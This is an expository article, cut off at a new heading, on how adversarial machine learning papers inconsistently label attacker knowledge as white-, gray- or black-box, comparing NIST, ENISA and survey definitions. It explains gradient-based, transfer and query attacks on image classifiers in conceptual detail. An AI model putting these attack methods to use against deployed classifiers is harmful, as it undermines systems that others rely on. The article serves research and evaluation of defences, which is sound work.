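# Inconsistent and mislabelled attacker-knowledge claims in adversarial machine learning papers

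## Threat models and the white-box, gray-box and black-box labels

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine learning models and defences against them. Every paper on an attack must assume how much the attacker knows, and authors usually express this assumption with a single label: white-box if the attacker can see inside the model, black-box if not, and gray-box for anything in between. Researchers do not agree on what each label includes. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a survey by Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), collected 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and found that their assumptions "can vary wildly". Two attacks with the same label may therefore require very different resources.

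### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model give a wrong answer. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, demonstrated one on GoogLeNet, a network that classifies photographs. GoogLeNet labelled the original photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then shifted every pixel value up or down by 0.007 on the network's internal scale, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. People cannot see the difference, but GoogLeNet labelled the altered photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

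The perturbation is the pattern the attacker adds to an input, and the perturbation budget, usually written ε, is the limit on its size. An altered input x′ counts as an adversarial example if the model misclassifies it and its distance from the original x is at most ε. Authors measure that distance in different ways. The most common rule for images allows each pixel to change by at most ε, while another allows the attacker to change a fixed number of pixels by any amount. A budget is hard to interpret without the scale of the pixel values. On a scale from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.3 is common for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because the digits are nearly pure black and white and people can still read them after the change. The same limit would ruin most photographs.

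An attack is untargeted if the attacker will accept any wrong answer and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model under attack (the target model) gives a wrong answer the attacker wanted. This rate can overstate how well an untargeted attack works, because models also make mistakes when nobody attacks them. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, another survey of the same type, compared attacks on classifiers that already got about 25% of unaltered photographs wrong. They propose squaring the success rate and subtracting the square of the ordinary error rate. An attack that succeeds 95.56% of the time on a model with a 24.39% ordinary error rate then scores 0.854. Many researchers avoid the problem by attacking only images that the model classifies correctly, but the practice differs from paper to paper.

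### What a threat model contains

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities assumed when evaluating an attack or a defence. This division into goal, knowledge and capabilities comes from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, guidelines for testing defences by Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019). They argue that a defence without a threat model is not a scientific claim, because either no experiment could contradict it or any experiment could.

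The attacker's goal is the outcome that counts as success. With a malware detector, the attacker may only want a malicious program to be classified as harmless. Capability is what the attacker can do to the input. For images, that mostly means the perturbation budget, which limits the size of the change. Such a limit is not always appropriate, because a malware author can rewrite as much of the program as they like provided that it still does its damage.

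Knowledge is what the attacker knows or holds about the model, its training data, its training procedure and its defence. The white-box, gray-box and black-box labels describe only this part of the threat model, not the attacker's goals or capabilities, so a "black-box attack" may be targeted or untargeted and may have any budget. Access to the model's outputs could count as a capability or as knowledge, because the attacker sends an input and learns from the output. Carlini and colleagues count it as knowledge.

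In the loosest common sense, a white-box attacker knows at least the model's architecture (how its layers are arranged and connected) and its parameters (the numbers set by training). A black-box attacker knows neither, and a gray-box attacker knows part of what a white-box attacker knows. Definitions vary beyond this. *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (Ge, Chau and colleagues, 2018) counts three different uses of "black-box" alone.

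### How the attacks work

The panda became a gibbon through a gradient-based attack. During training, a loss function measures how wrong the network's answer is, and the gradient of the loss shows which way to adjust each parameter to make the answer better. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels instead. It shows, for every pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would make the answer worse, and the attacker moves every pixel by the full budget in the harmful direction:

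x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, θ the parameters, y the correct label, and "sign" keeps only the direction of each gradient entry. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes the targeted version, in which the attacker uses the loss for the desired wrong label and subtracts the step to make that label more likely. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that such tiny changes have a large effect because there are so many of them. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the perturbation moves the output by ε·m·n, which grows with n even though no input moves by more than ε. In their simplest test case, a linear classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s, one such step with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

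A single gradient step is quick but crude. Stronger attacks take many small steps, recompute the gradient after each one, and move the image back inside the budget whenever it leaves. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses the version called projected gradient descent, or PGD. With one step or many, the attacker needs the network's parameters, θ, to compute its exact gradient, which is why the basic gradient attack is white-box.

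In a transfer attack, an attacker who lacks the target's parameters uses a surrogate model instead. The attacker trains or downloads the surrogate, runs a gradient-based attack on it with full access, and then submits the resulting images to the target. Carlini and colleagues, citing 2016 work by Papernot and colleagues, note that an example made for one model will often fool another with a different architecture and training set. Some surrogates work better than others. The ordinary digit classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues tested misclassified 89.4% of the examples built directly against that kind of network, but only 40.9% of those built on a second network, which they had trained to resist attack. According to Suya and colleagues, success depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the target and on how well the attack on the surrogate finds weaknesses that the two models share.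 An obvious possible source of that resemblance is the attacker's knowledge of the target.

A query attack needs no surrogate. The attacker sends an input to the target, reads the answer, changes the input and tries again. If the target returns a confidence score for each category, the attacker can change the image slightly, see how the scores move, and estimate the gradient that a white-box attacker would compute. If it returns only the winning label, the attacker can start from an image that already gets the desired wrong answer and move it step by step towards the original, rejecting any step that loses that answer. Carlini and colleagues report that one attack of this second kind often finds perturbations about as small as those from the best white-box attacks, but needs many more queries. The number of queries varies widely between attacks. Suya and colleagues describe untargeted attacks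 that often succeed in fewer than 100 queries when the target returns all its scores, while for a targeted attack with one score per answer they set the limit at 100,000. Some attackers use both queries and a surrogate, either to reduce the number of queries or to improve the surrogate.

### What depends on the label

Readers take a black-box result as a warning about deployed services. The usual reason, given by Suya and colleagues, is that companies do not reveal the models behind their products, so an attack that works without the internals is the more practical threat. This inference is sound only if an outsider could get everything else the attack used. Suya and colleagues also point out that an outsider can probably collect plenty of roughly similar data but is unlikely to be able to draw from the same source as a company's private training set. A transfer attack whose surrogate was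 trained on data from that source may count as black-box under some definitions and still be impossible for anyone outside the company to carry out.

The label defines which attackers a defence's robustness claim covers. Mądry and colleagues trained networks to resist PGD. On MNIST, their best network still classified more than 89% of the images correctly under the strongest white-box attacks they tried, and more than 95% under black-box attacks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the figures were 46% and more than 64%. The defence is the same in both cases, so the 18-point gap on CIFAR-10 comes from the attack, and readers need to know which attacker each figure refers to in order to use it.

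Carlini and colleagues hold that robustness against white-box attackers implies robustness against black-box ones, but not the reverse. This is right in principle, since the better-informed attacker can always ignore what they know. But passing a particular white-box test doesn't prove robustness, because the attack used may be a poor one. For example, Goodfellow and colleagues' attack-resistant network misclassified 17.9% of the one-step examples aimed at it directly and 19.6% of those transferred from the ordinary network, so the attacker with less knowledge did slightly better. Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to look for this pattern in their guidelines, since some defences only make the gradient useless to the attacker without fixing the underlying errors.

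A defence's threat model also applies to papers that attack it. If the designers of a defence claim robustness up to a stated budget, researchers may learn something from an attack with a larger budget, but that attack has not broken the defence.

### Three different faults

Complaints about attacker-knowledge claims tend to run together three things that call for different remedies.

A paper may use a label in a sense that the reader does not expect. In *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (2019), the black-box attacker doesn't know the model's parameters, training methods or training data, and sees only the answers to queries. Mądry and colleagues used "black-box" for attacks from an independently trained copy of their own network, which Fenaux and Kerschbaum found to require the training data and the original training function, among other things. Mądry and colleagues openly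 described transfer attackers as people who may know the rough architecture and the training set, but a reader who applies the stricter definition to their 64% figure will think it refers to a much less informed attacker. Defining the label where it appears is enough to prevent this misreading.

Another fault is an unstated assumption. Fenaux and Kerschbaum found one when they compared transfer attacks on photograph classifiers. The BIA attack succeeded 93.48% of the time and the LGV attack 72.4%, with the same kinds of information about the target. BIA's budget was 10 of 256 brightness levels, but they found no stated budget for LGV. They therefore could not work out how much of the 21-point difference came from a better method and how much from a different budget, though they suspected both contributed. This assumption concerned the attacker's capability, but leaving out an assumption about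 the attacker's knowledge does the same harm. A definition cannot supply the missing fact, so the reader has to find it in the code or an appendix, or ask the authors.

The most serious fault is a statement about the attacker that the paper's own experiment contradicts. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues, 2017) defines white-box attackers as having the architecture, the parameters and the training data, and black-box attackers as not having access to this information. But its black-box experiment trains the surrogate on the same training data as the target. This attacker does not fit the paper's definition of black-box, so either the definition or the name of the experiment has to change.

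None of the three faults implies intent to mislead. Grosse and colleagues disclosed the shared training data where they described the experiment, and explained that they wanted to simulate the worst case. In a paper on a defence, that choice makes the test harder to pass, so the mismatch did not make their result look better. The same mismatch in a paper that proposes an attack would make the attack look more widely usable than it is. When a claim and an experiment disagree, it helps to check whether the error raises or lowers the headline number.

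The checks start with the label and the definition it follows. The next step is to list everything the attacker used, because two attacks can't be compared on equal terms without that list. Three items on it need a closer look, in this order: the surrogate's training data, the attacker's knowledge of the defence, and the feedback from the target model. The same checks, with some changes, apply to privacy attacks, attacks that poison the training data, and attacks on language models. An author who has worked through these checks has most of the information needed to write a threat-model statement that readers can check.

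## Find out which definition the label follows: NIST, ENISA and academic surveys

A paper that calls its attack black-box may define the term, cite another source's definition, or leave it undefined, and the first step is to find out which. If the paper has its own definition, the reader only has to check that the experiments follow it. A citation is less helpful than it looks, because the usual reference works disagree and the most official one supports more than one definition.

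The definitions differ mainly on three questions. Does a white-box attacker have the training data, or just the model? Can an attacker with same-distribution data (data from the same source as the target's training data, but not necessarily the same examples) still count as black-box? Does a black-box attacker have to query the target?

### NIST's general definitions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the closest thing the field has to an official vocabulary. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's March 2025 guide, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues aim for a standard terminology that unifies earlier work. The guidance is voluntary, and they describe their definitions as a starting point.

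The guide sorts attacks on predictive models, which classify things or predict quantities rather than generate text or images, by the stage of learning and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Section 2.1.4 covers attacker knowledge and defines all three labels.

Under this definition, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, "including the training data, model architecture, and model hyperparameters". Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before training, such as how much each training step changes the parameters. The list leaves out the trained parameters, though "full knowledge" must include them. The definition also covers adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence.

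A black-box attacker has minimal knowledge of the target, and sometimes none. The attacker might be able to query the target but knows nothing else about its training. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical because they use interfaces open to ordinary users.

Gray-box covers everything between white-box and black-box. The attacker might know the architecture but not the parameters, or "the model and its parameters but not the training data". Another common gray-box attacker has data from the same distribution as the training data and knows the feature representation, meaning the form in which data reach the model. A malware detector may receive only numbers that other software computes from a program, and an attacker who doesn't know which numbers those are can't tell which changes to the program will affect the detector. For photographs, the features are usually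 just the pixels, so the attacker already knows the representation. A framework by Suciu and colleagues makes finer distinctions within gray-box.

The scheme classes query access as one of the attacker's capabilities, whereas Carlini and colleagues count it as knowledge. Query access is optional in the scheme's black-box definition, so an attacker who sends 100,000 queries and one who sends none can both be black-box.

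### Two meanings of white-box

Later in the same guide, Vassilev and colleagues discuss evasion attacks, their term for attacks that use adversarial examples against a finished model. In section 2.2.1 they describe the white-box attacker as having full knowledge of the model's architecture and parameters. They refer back to section 2.1.4 as if the two descriptions matched, but the earlier one also includes knowledge of the training data.

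This matters for a very common kind of attack, in which a developer publishes a model's weights (its parameters) but keeps the training data private. An attacker downloads the model and runs PGD on it. Each step of PGD needs only the model, an input and the input's correct label. The attacker can take a photograph and label it, so the attack doesn't require the training data.

This attack is white-box under the evasion section's description but gray-box under the general definitions, which list an attacker who knows the model and its parameters but not the training data as an example of gray-box. Two papers could therefore use the same attack, label it differently, and both cite NIST correctly.

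For evasion, the narrower definition is more useful. The gradient at a given input depends on the trained model's parameters, so an attacker who has them computes the same gradient with or without the training data. The broader definition also leaves it unclear whether the label describes what the researchers had or what their attack used. Researchers who attack a CIFAR-10 classifier in a laboratory normally have the whole training set, but a standard gradient-based attack doesn't use it.

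The broader definition makes more sense for poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the model during training, usually by adding or altering training examples. The damage a bad example does depends partly on the rest of the training set. Vassilev and colleagues describe two early poisoning attacks, one on a system that generated signatures for detecting computer worms and one on spam filters. They call both white-box because the attackers knew the training algorithm, the features, the training data and the models.

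Neither definition fits membership inference well. This is a privacy attack that tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training set, and an attacker who already holds the training set has nothing left to infer. The label probably has two meanings because the general definition has to cover several kinds of attack with different needs, while the evasion section has to cover only one. The wording is inconsistent even for poisoning. The guide says some attacks may need "white-box access to the model and training data", but it would not need to name the data separately if the label already included it.

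### Where a transfer attack belongs

The guide is even less consistent about transfer attacks. In the overview that opens the evasion chapter, Vassilev and colleagues list transfer as a way to create adversarial examples in black-box settings, alongside several methods that use queries to estimate what they need. They describe these settings as ones where the attacker has only query access, but a transfer attacker might make no queries at all.

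Section 2.2.2, on black-box evasion, describes an attacker who can query the target but has no prior knowledge of its architecture or training data. It names two main classes of attack, score-based attacks, in which the target returns confidence scores, and decision-based attacks, in which it returns only the predicted label. Transfer attacks belong to neither class. The guide's list of capabilities also links black-box evasion to query access.

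Transfer has its own section, 2.2.3, which introduces it as a method for "restrictive threat models" but doesn't label it white-, gray- or black-box. Vassilev and colleagues explain there that Papernot and colleagues trained their surrogates using queries to the target, while others trained a group of models without querying it. But the section doesn't cover the source of the surrogate's training data, which can make an attack gray-box under the general definitions.

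So a transfer attack whose surrogate was trained on same-distribution data also gets two labels, gray-box under the general definitions and black-box under the overview of evasion. This discrepancy is more serious than the weights-only attack's shift between white-box and gray-box, because readers take "black-box" to mean that an outsider could carry out the attack.

In the poisoning chapter, Vassilev and colleagues describe transfer as the most popular method in gray-box settings for attacks that degrade a model's overall performance. The attacker builds the bad training examples against a surrogate model and then inserts them into the target's training data. Access to the training data doesn't explain why transfer is gray-box here but black-box for evasion, because the same chapter calls label flipping a black-box strategy, and label flipping also involves supplying training examples, with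 wrong labels.

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes one in which researchers evaded Proofpoint's email protection. According to Vassilev and colleagues' summary, the researchers trained a "shadow" model and used what they learned from it against the real system. The summary doesn't include what the researchers trained the shadow model on, so readers can't tell from it alone whether the attack was gray-box or black-box.

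The glossary has no entry for white-box, gray-box or black-box, since its purpose is to explain terms that the main text leaves undefined. It does define query access, as the ability to send queries to a trained model and obtain its predictions or generations. The guide uses three names for surrogate models, so a search for them should include "substitute", "surrogate" and, for the Proofpoint case, "shadow".

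### What changed between the editions

A paper from 2024 that cites NIST probably means the previous edition. That edition is numbered AI 100-2e2023 but dated January 2024, so papers may cite it under either year. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024) used almost the same general definitions as the later edition. The white-box attacker already had the training data, and the three gray-box examples were the same. The differences are small, but several concern the disputed labels.

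The 2025 edition added a second definition, which describes a white-box evasion attacker as someone with the architecture and parameters. The 2024 edition states what a white-box attacker knows only in its general definition, under which a weights-only attack is gray-box. It also says that the early gradient-based attacks need "white-box access to the model", which suggests that a weights-only attack is white-box, but it doesn't define the phrase.

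The requirement for access to the training data also became weaker. In 2024 Vassilev and colleagues wrote that access to the data, source code and parameters is crucial for white-box attacks, even if the attacker can't modify them. The 2025 wording is that such access may be crucial for "stronger" white-box attacks. This implies that some weaker white-box attacks don't need it, which is hard to reconcile with defining white-box attacks by full knowledge.

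The 2024 edition described black-box attackers as having "minimal knowledge" in one sentence and "no knowledge of the AI system" two sentences later. The 2025 edition describes them as having minimal knowledge and sometimes none. This is closer to how people use the term, but it sets no clear boundary. An author who considers same-distribution data minimal knowledge can now cite the definition to defend the black-box label, though the gray-box examples a few lines later count against it.

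In the overview of evasion, the transfer attacker builds examples on "a different model architecture" in the 2024 edition and on "a different model" in the 2025 edition. Taken literally, only the 2025 wording covers the attack behind Mądry and colleagues' black-box figures, which used a copy of their own network. The 2024 edition isn't strict about this, since the wording in its section on transfer is only "a different model".

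The statement "we use the NIST definition" therefore does not identify which definition a paper uses. A usable citation gives the edition and section, or preferably the exact sentence.

### ENISA's list of threats

*Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021), published by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, is meant to help project teams find the threats to their systems, the weaknesses behind each threat, and the controls that would address them. It lists six main threats and seven sub-threats, none of which is a level of attacker knowledge.

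One of ENISA's main threats is evasion, in which the attacker looks for small changes to an input that produce a large change in the output. A sub-threat of evasion is the use of adversarial examples "crafted in white or grey box conditions", where the attacker has information such as the model or its parameters and can build adversarial examples directly, for instance from the model's gradient. ENISA gives FGSM, the one-step attack by Goodfellow and colleagues, as an example. The entry doesn't separate white box from gray box, so it covers the weights-only attack that NIST's guide puts in two categories, but it doesn't distinguish that attack from one by an attacker with full knowledge of the system.

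ENISA's table of threats has no black-box entry. The closest entry is "oracle", a separate main threat in which the attacker sends the model carefully chosen inputs and studies its outputs. The attacker may want to copy the model or learn about its training data, and ENISA notes that an oracle attack can help prepare an evasion or poisoning attack. Under this classification, a query attack that ends in an adversarial example counts as two threats, oracle followed by evasion.

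The weaknesses that ENISA connects with each threat make the categories a little harder still to separate. ENISA lists two for the white-or-gray entry: too much information available about the model, and too much information in the model's outputs. Anybody who can query a model sees its outputs, so an attacker who estimates the gradient from very detailed confidence scores could arguably belong under this entry as well as under oracle.

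None of this is a great problem for someone securing a product, who mainly needs to know what to protect. The scheme even treats a leak of training data as a separate threat, "data disclosure", so a team would consider how the attacker got the surrogate's data and not only that they have it. The usual labels don't make this distinction. But the scheme offers very little to someone comparing two attacks in the literature.

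An earlier report, ENISA's *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020), is more confusing. It lists a threat named "White-box, targeted or non-targeted" but describes only the attacker's goal, which is misclassification into either a class the attacker chooses or any wrong class. "White-box" refers to what the attacker knows, which the description doesn't mention. The same list includes "Transferability of adversarial attacks" as a separate threat, also without stating a level of knowledge. Its description mixes the transfer of adversarial examples with the different problem of whether a model will work well in a new setting.

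ENISA also writes in its introduction that developers often base AI software on "fully black-box models", and a footnote adds that white-box models are open to attack too, because attackers have widely accessible information about them. Here the terms describe the model, not the attacker's knowledge. In this sense, which is common outside security, a black-box model is one whose workings people can't follow. That includes nearly every large neural network, even one whose weights anyone can download. A paper can therefore correctly report a white-box attack on a black-box model, and a reader who sees "black-box" in a title should check whether it describes the attack or the model.

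### What academic surveys add

Academic surveys tend to be more precise, and they still disagree. Biggio and Roli (2018), in *Wild Patterns*, a survey of the field's first ten years, break the attacker's knowledge into four components:

θ = (D, X, f, w)

D is the training data, X the set of features, f the learning algorithm and w the trained parameters (and hyperparameters). Here θ stands for everything the attacker knows, whereas in the gradient formula it stands for a network's parameters. An attacker with perfect knowledge knows all four, which Biggio and Roli call white-box. Their definition includes the training data, as NIST's general definition does.

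Their limited-knowledge, or gray-box, attacker knows the features X but not the training data or the parameters. The attacker collects substitute data D̂ from a similar source, ideally from the same distribution, and trains a surrogate on it to estimate the parameters as ŵ. If the attacker knows the learning algorithm f, this is written (D̂, X, f, ŵ). Otherwise the attacker has to choose an algorithm f̂, which gives (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ). The hats mark what the attacker has guessed or substituted.

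The zero-knowledge, or black-box, attacker doesn't know the exact features either, so this attacker's knowledge is written as (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ). The attacker can still query the system and learn from its answers. Biggio and Roli point out that "zero" is an exaggeration, because any attacker knows what task the system performs and must have some idea which changes to the input could affect it. For example, if a detector watches what a program does when it runs, adding code that never runs won't help a malicious program evade it.

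This notation is an improvement because it shows what the attacker has in place of each missing item. It also shows a weakness of the labels, which is that the second limited-knowledge attacker and the zero-knowledge attacker differ only in the feature component. That component hardly matters for an image classifier that takes raw pixels, so whether the attacker is gray-box or black-box depends mostly on whether they send queries.

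*Adversarial Attacks and Defences*, another survey, by Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues (2018), uses a different definition and divides black-box attackers into three types. The "non-adaptive" type has access to the distribution of the target's training data, trains a local model on samples from it, attacks that model, and uses the results against the target. The "adaptive" type doesn't have the distribution but can send the target inputs it chooses. The "strict" type can only collect input-output pairs, without choosing the inputs.

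Biggio and Roli's limited-knowledge attacker and Chakraborty and colleagues' non-adaptive attacker work in much the same way. Both train a surrogate model on data from the same distribution as the target's training data, then transfer the attack to the target. Biggio and Roli call this gray-box, while Chakraborty and colleagues call it black-box.

The word "adaptive" is also used in two senses. Chakraborty and colleagues call an attacker adaptive if they choose each query based on the answers to earlier ones. In work on defences, an adaptive attack is one designed to defeat the particular defence. An attack can be adaptive in either sense without the other.

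### One attacker, several labels

One example makes the disagreement easier to measure. Suppose a hospital trains a network to sort X-rays into healthy and diseased. An attacker obtains other X-rays taken at the same hospital, on the same machines and over the same years, but none from the training set. The attacker trains a surrogate on these X-rays with an architecture they choose, runs PGD on it, and submits one altered X-ray to the hospital's system. They have never sent the system anything before and don't know its architecture or parameters. The system has no special defence. Researchers can reproduce this by splitting a public data set in two and training the target on one half and the surrogate on the other.

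| Source | Label for this attacker | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues, 2025, general definitions | Gray-box | Same-distribution data and known features are a gray-box example |
| Vassilev and colleagues, 2025, overview of evasion | Black-box | Transfer is among the black-box methods |
| Vassilev and colleagues, 2025, section on black-box evasion | Unclear | The attacker lacks the architecture and training data, but both classes of attack use queries |
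| Vassilev and colleagues, 2025, section on transfer | None | The section mentions only "restrictive threat models" |
| ENISA, 2021 | None; the threat is evasion | The attacker has no inside information and sends no exploratory queries |
| ENISA, 2020 | None; the threat is transferability | The entry has no level of knowledge |
| Biggio and Roli | Gray-box (limited knowledge) | The attacker knows the features and has substitute data |
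| Chakraborty and colleagues | Black-box (non-adaptive) | The attacker has the training distribution and a local model |
| Grosse and colleagues | Black-box | The attacker lacks the architecture, the parameters and the training data |

The attacker is black-box in three rows, gray-box in two, and has no clear label in the other four, although the attack is the same in every row. The difficult part of the attack is getting the hospital's X-rays, so a reader who knew only that it was "black-box according to the literature" would know almost nothing about whether an outsider could carry it out.

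Small changes to the example change the labels again. If the attacker uses the same X-rays that the hospital trained on, the attack no longer fits the black-box definition of Grosse and colleagues, but it is still a transfer attack and so still black-box in NIST's overview of evasion. If the attacker uses unrelated X-rays from the internet instead of the hospital's, there is little reason to call the attack gray-box under NIST's general definitions. The attack would then be more practical but probably less successful.

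### Tracing a label in a paper

Readers can start with the threat-model section or, if there isn't one, the first use of the label in the main text, since abstracts rarely define terms. The definition should answer the three questions about training data, same-distribution data and queries. If it answers only one, the other two remain open, and readers should not answer them from memory.

When a paper cites a definition, it's worth finding the passage in the source that the authors could have meant. For NIST's guide, that means checking the edition, then comparing the general definitions with the chapter on the relevant kind of attack. For a survey, the subtype matters as much as whether the attack is called black-box or white-box. Chakraborty and colleagues, for example, use "black-box" both for an attacker who has the training distribution but sends no queries and for one who sends queries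 but doesn't have the distribution.

If a paper neither defines its label nor cites a definition, the reader has to infer the meaning from the method. One example is the transfer attack on the networks of Mądry and colleagues, which uses a separately trained copy. Under NIST's general definitions, this attacker is gray-box because they know the architecture but not the parameters. Under NIST's section on black-box evasion, the attacker is not black-box because they know the architecture and the training data, either of which is enough to exclude them. Under its overview of evasion, they are black-box because the attack works by transfer. Each classification is defensible, and comparing them shows the reader what the attacker knew, which is not clear from the label alone.

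It also helps to check that the paper uses the label consistently. A label's meaning can shift between the abstract, the threat-model section and the column headings in the results, especially when figures for competing attacks come from earlier papers, each of which may have used the label in its own sense. In notes or in a review, adding a short description in brackets prevents most misunderstandings, as in "black-box (same-distribution data, no queries)" or "white-box (weights only)".

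### One vocabulary or no labels

There are two obvious ways to end the confusion. Everyone could adopt the same definitions, or everyone could stop using the labels.

A standard vocabulary would prevent misreadings when a paper uses a term in a sense the reader doesn't expect, and it would make searches and comparisons easier. Vassilev and colleagues wrote their guide partly because different communities in machine learning and security use different terms and need a common language. They assign identification numbers to classes of attack, and black-box evasion has its own, which would let a database or a regulator refer to it unambiguously. But a standard that puts one attack in two categories is still ambiguous. A standard also won't change what the labels mean in papers that are already published.

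The case for dropping the labels is that three terms are too few to describe what attackers know. Even if we leave out queries, which NIST's guide treats as a capability, an attacker may know nothing about the model, only its architecture, or its architecture and parameters. They may have no relevant data, data from the same distribution as the training set, or the training set itself. They may or may not know about the defence. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 different attackers. If white-box means knowing everything and black-box means knowing nothing, each covers one of the eighteen, and gray-box covers the other sixteen. If white-box means having the architecture and parameters, as in NIST's section on evasion, it covers six. The size of the white-box group therefore depends on which definition the author follows, and readers learn little more from "gray-box" than that the attacker isn't at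 either extreme.

Dropping the three labels wouldn't solve the problem, however. ENISA's 2021 list of threats has no knowledge scale, so nobody can use it to tell a well-informed evasion attack from a poorly informed one. Authors need short names for their table headings and would invent new ones if they lost these. The labels are also the only way to find most of the existing literature.

Researchers should keep the labels as headings but stop treating them as specifications. For a white-box claim, they should state whether the attacker has the training data. For a black-box claim, they should state the source of the surrogate's data and the number of queries. Most papers could do this in a sentence. NIST could help with little effort by defining white-box separately for evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks, and by deciding whether a surrogate trained on same-distribution data makes an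 attack gray-box.

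## List what the attacker used, and compare attacks on equal terms

A paper can define its label and still mislead readers about the attacker. *MadNet* (2019), which proposes a defence for image classifiers, defines a black-box attacker as one with "no knowledge of our system". This attacker doesn't know the architecture or the defence and can't compute the gradient. But the definition lets the attacker collect the target's outputs and use its training data. An attacker with the entire training set knows a good deal about the system, so "no knowledge" doesn't fit the rest of the definition.

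The remedy is to ignore the label and list everything the attack used. Researchers have published several schemes for doing this. Three are useful in different ways, but none is complete, so a reader needs items from all three.

### Features, algorithms, instances and leverage

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report*, proposed FAIL, a model of the attacker with four dimensions: features, algorithms, instances and leverage. They had in mind systems such as a commercial malware detector, whose architecture may be public while its training data come privately from customers' machines. Some of its features are easy to guess, such as the system calls a program makes, and others are secret, such as a reputation score. An attacker could know any combination of these.

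In FAIL, an input is a list of features, x = (x₁, …, xₙ). The feature dimension describes which features the attacker can read, and leverage describes which ones the attacker can change. The two sets may differ. Suciu and colleagues studied a system that predicts which software vulnerabilities criminals will exploit, partly from what people write on Twitter. An attacker can post tweets to change how often certain words appear, but can't edit the vulnerability databases that supply other features. As a side effect, the tweets raise the tweet count, which may be a feature too.

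The algorithm dimension covers the type of model, the training procedure and the trained parameters. The instance dimension covers the labelled training examples that the attacker has, which may be all or part of the target's training set, or a substitute that the attacker collected independently.

Suciu and colleagues used the scheme to review earlier papers. For each dimension, they recorded whether the paper specified the attacker's limits ("yes", "omitted" or "irrelevant") and whether its experiments tested those limits. For *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, they marked the algorithm dimension "yes" because the paper stated that its attack needs the target's parameters. They marked the instance dimension "irrelevant" because the attack doesn't use the training set, and features "omitted". Omitting features does little harm in a paper on images, but in a paper on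 malware it could hide the hardest part of the attack.

The distinction between "omitted" and "irrelevant" is the most useful part of the method, because a blank in a threat model could mean either that the authors forgot to mention something or that the attacker doesn't need it. The feature dimension also separates attackers who share a label. Suciu and colleagues cite two earlier papers with black-box attackers. The attacker in one knew the full feature representation, while the attacker in the other knew only the raw data.

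FAIL has no dimension for queries. Suciu and colleagues treat the maximum number of queries and the need to get past a defence as constraints outside the four dimensions. Two attackers can therefore have the same FAIL description even if one sends 100,000 queries and the other sends none. Suciu and colleagues also give the old labels yet another meaning by applying white-box, gray-box and black-box to the algorithm dimension alone, so an attacker could be white-box in this sense without having any training examples.

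### Queries, feedback and data

Suya and colleagues designed their scheme for attacks that don't use the model's internals, so it separates attackers that most papers would group together as black-box. It also has four dimensions. Query access is whether the attacker can send inputs to the target and learn from the answers before the final attempt. Feedback is what each answer contains, which may be only the top label, confidence scores for the top few labels, or scores for every label.

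The remaining dimensions describe the data the attacker starts with. Quality is how much the distribution of these data overlaps with that of the target's training data, either in the images or in the labels. The overlap can be absent, partial or complete. Quantity is whether there are enough data to train a useful model. Suya and colleagues suggest counting the data as sufficient if a surrogate trained on them comes within a chosen distance of the target's accuracy, but they don't fix that distance.

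The survey covers 164 attacks, found by searching the main security, machine learning and computer vision conferences from 2014 to 2023 and following citations. Of these, 102 were published at major security and machine learning conferences. A table of the attacks shows which kinds of attacker researchers had studied. Its six rows combine three levels of quality with two of quantity. It has one column for attackers without queries and three for the different kinds of feedback, which makes 24 cells in total.

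About 60 of the works cited in the table are in a single cell, for attackers with no queries, complete overlap and insufficient data. The next largest groups use no data, with about 27 works assuming that the target returns every score and about 22 that it returns only the label.

Twelve of the 24 cells are empty. Suya and colleagues found no attacks, whatever the feedback, for an attacker with plenty of data that overlap only partly or not at all with the target's, which leaves eight cells empty. They found only one attack designed for targets that return the top few scores, so five of that column's six cells are empty. Real attackers might well face both situations. Someone attacking a medical image classifier could use ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, and commercial services with thousands of labels have little reason to return a score for each. The empty cells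 don't show that such attacks are impossible or weak, but they do mean that most published success rates for transfer attacks describe an attacker with unusually suitable data, or with a model that somebody else trained on such data.

Pretrained surrogates explain why the fullest cell combines complete overlap with insufficient data. Suppose an attacker downloads a public image classifier and uses it to build adversarial examples without collecting any images. A paper could accurately say that this attack requires no training data, but if the downloaded model and the target were both trained on ImageNet, the attacker still benefits from complete overlap. In such cases, Suya and colleagues record the quantity of data as zero and judge its quality by the surrogate's training data.

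An entry such as "pretrained surrogate, no data" is incomplete unless it lists the surrogate's training data. It should also show whether an outsider could get an equivalent model. Outsiders can easily get one for photographs, because many good classifiers are free to download. Suya and colleagues warn that this may not be true in other domains, especially those where security matters most.

Their scheme doesn't cover the attacker's knowledge of the architecture, the training procedure or the defence. This matters in their own transfer experiments, where no surrogate had the same architecture as a target, but each of the four ordinary targets had a surrogate from the same family. They attacked DenseNet-201 with the help of DenseNet-121, ResNet-101 with ResNet-50, VGG-19 with VGG-16, and Inception-v3 with Inception-v4. An attacker who knew nothing about the target might not have had such well-matched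 surrogates, though these families are popular and a lucky guess is quite plausible.

### Which attacker knows more

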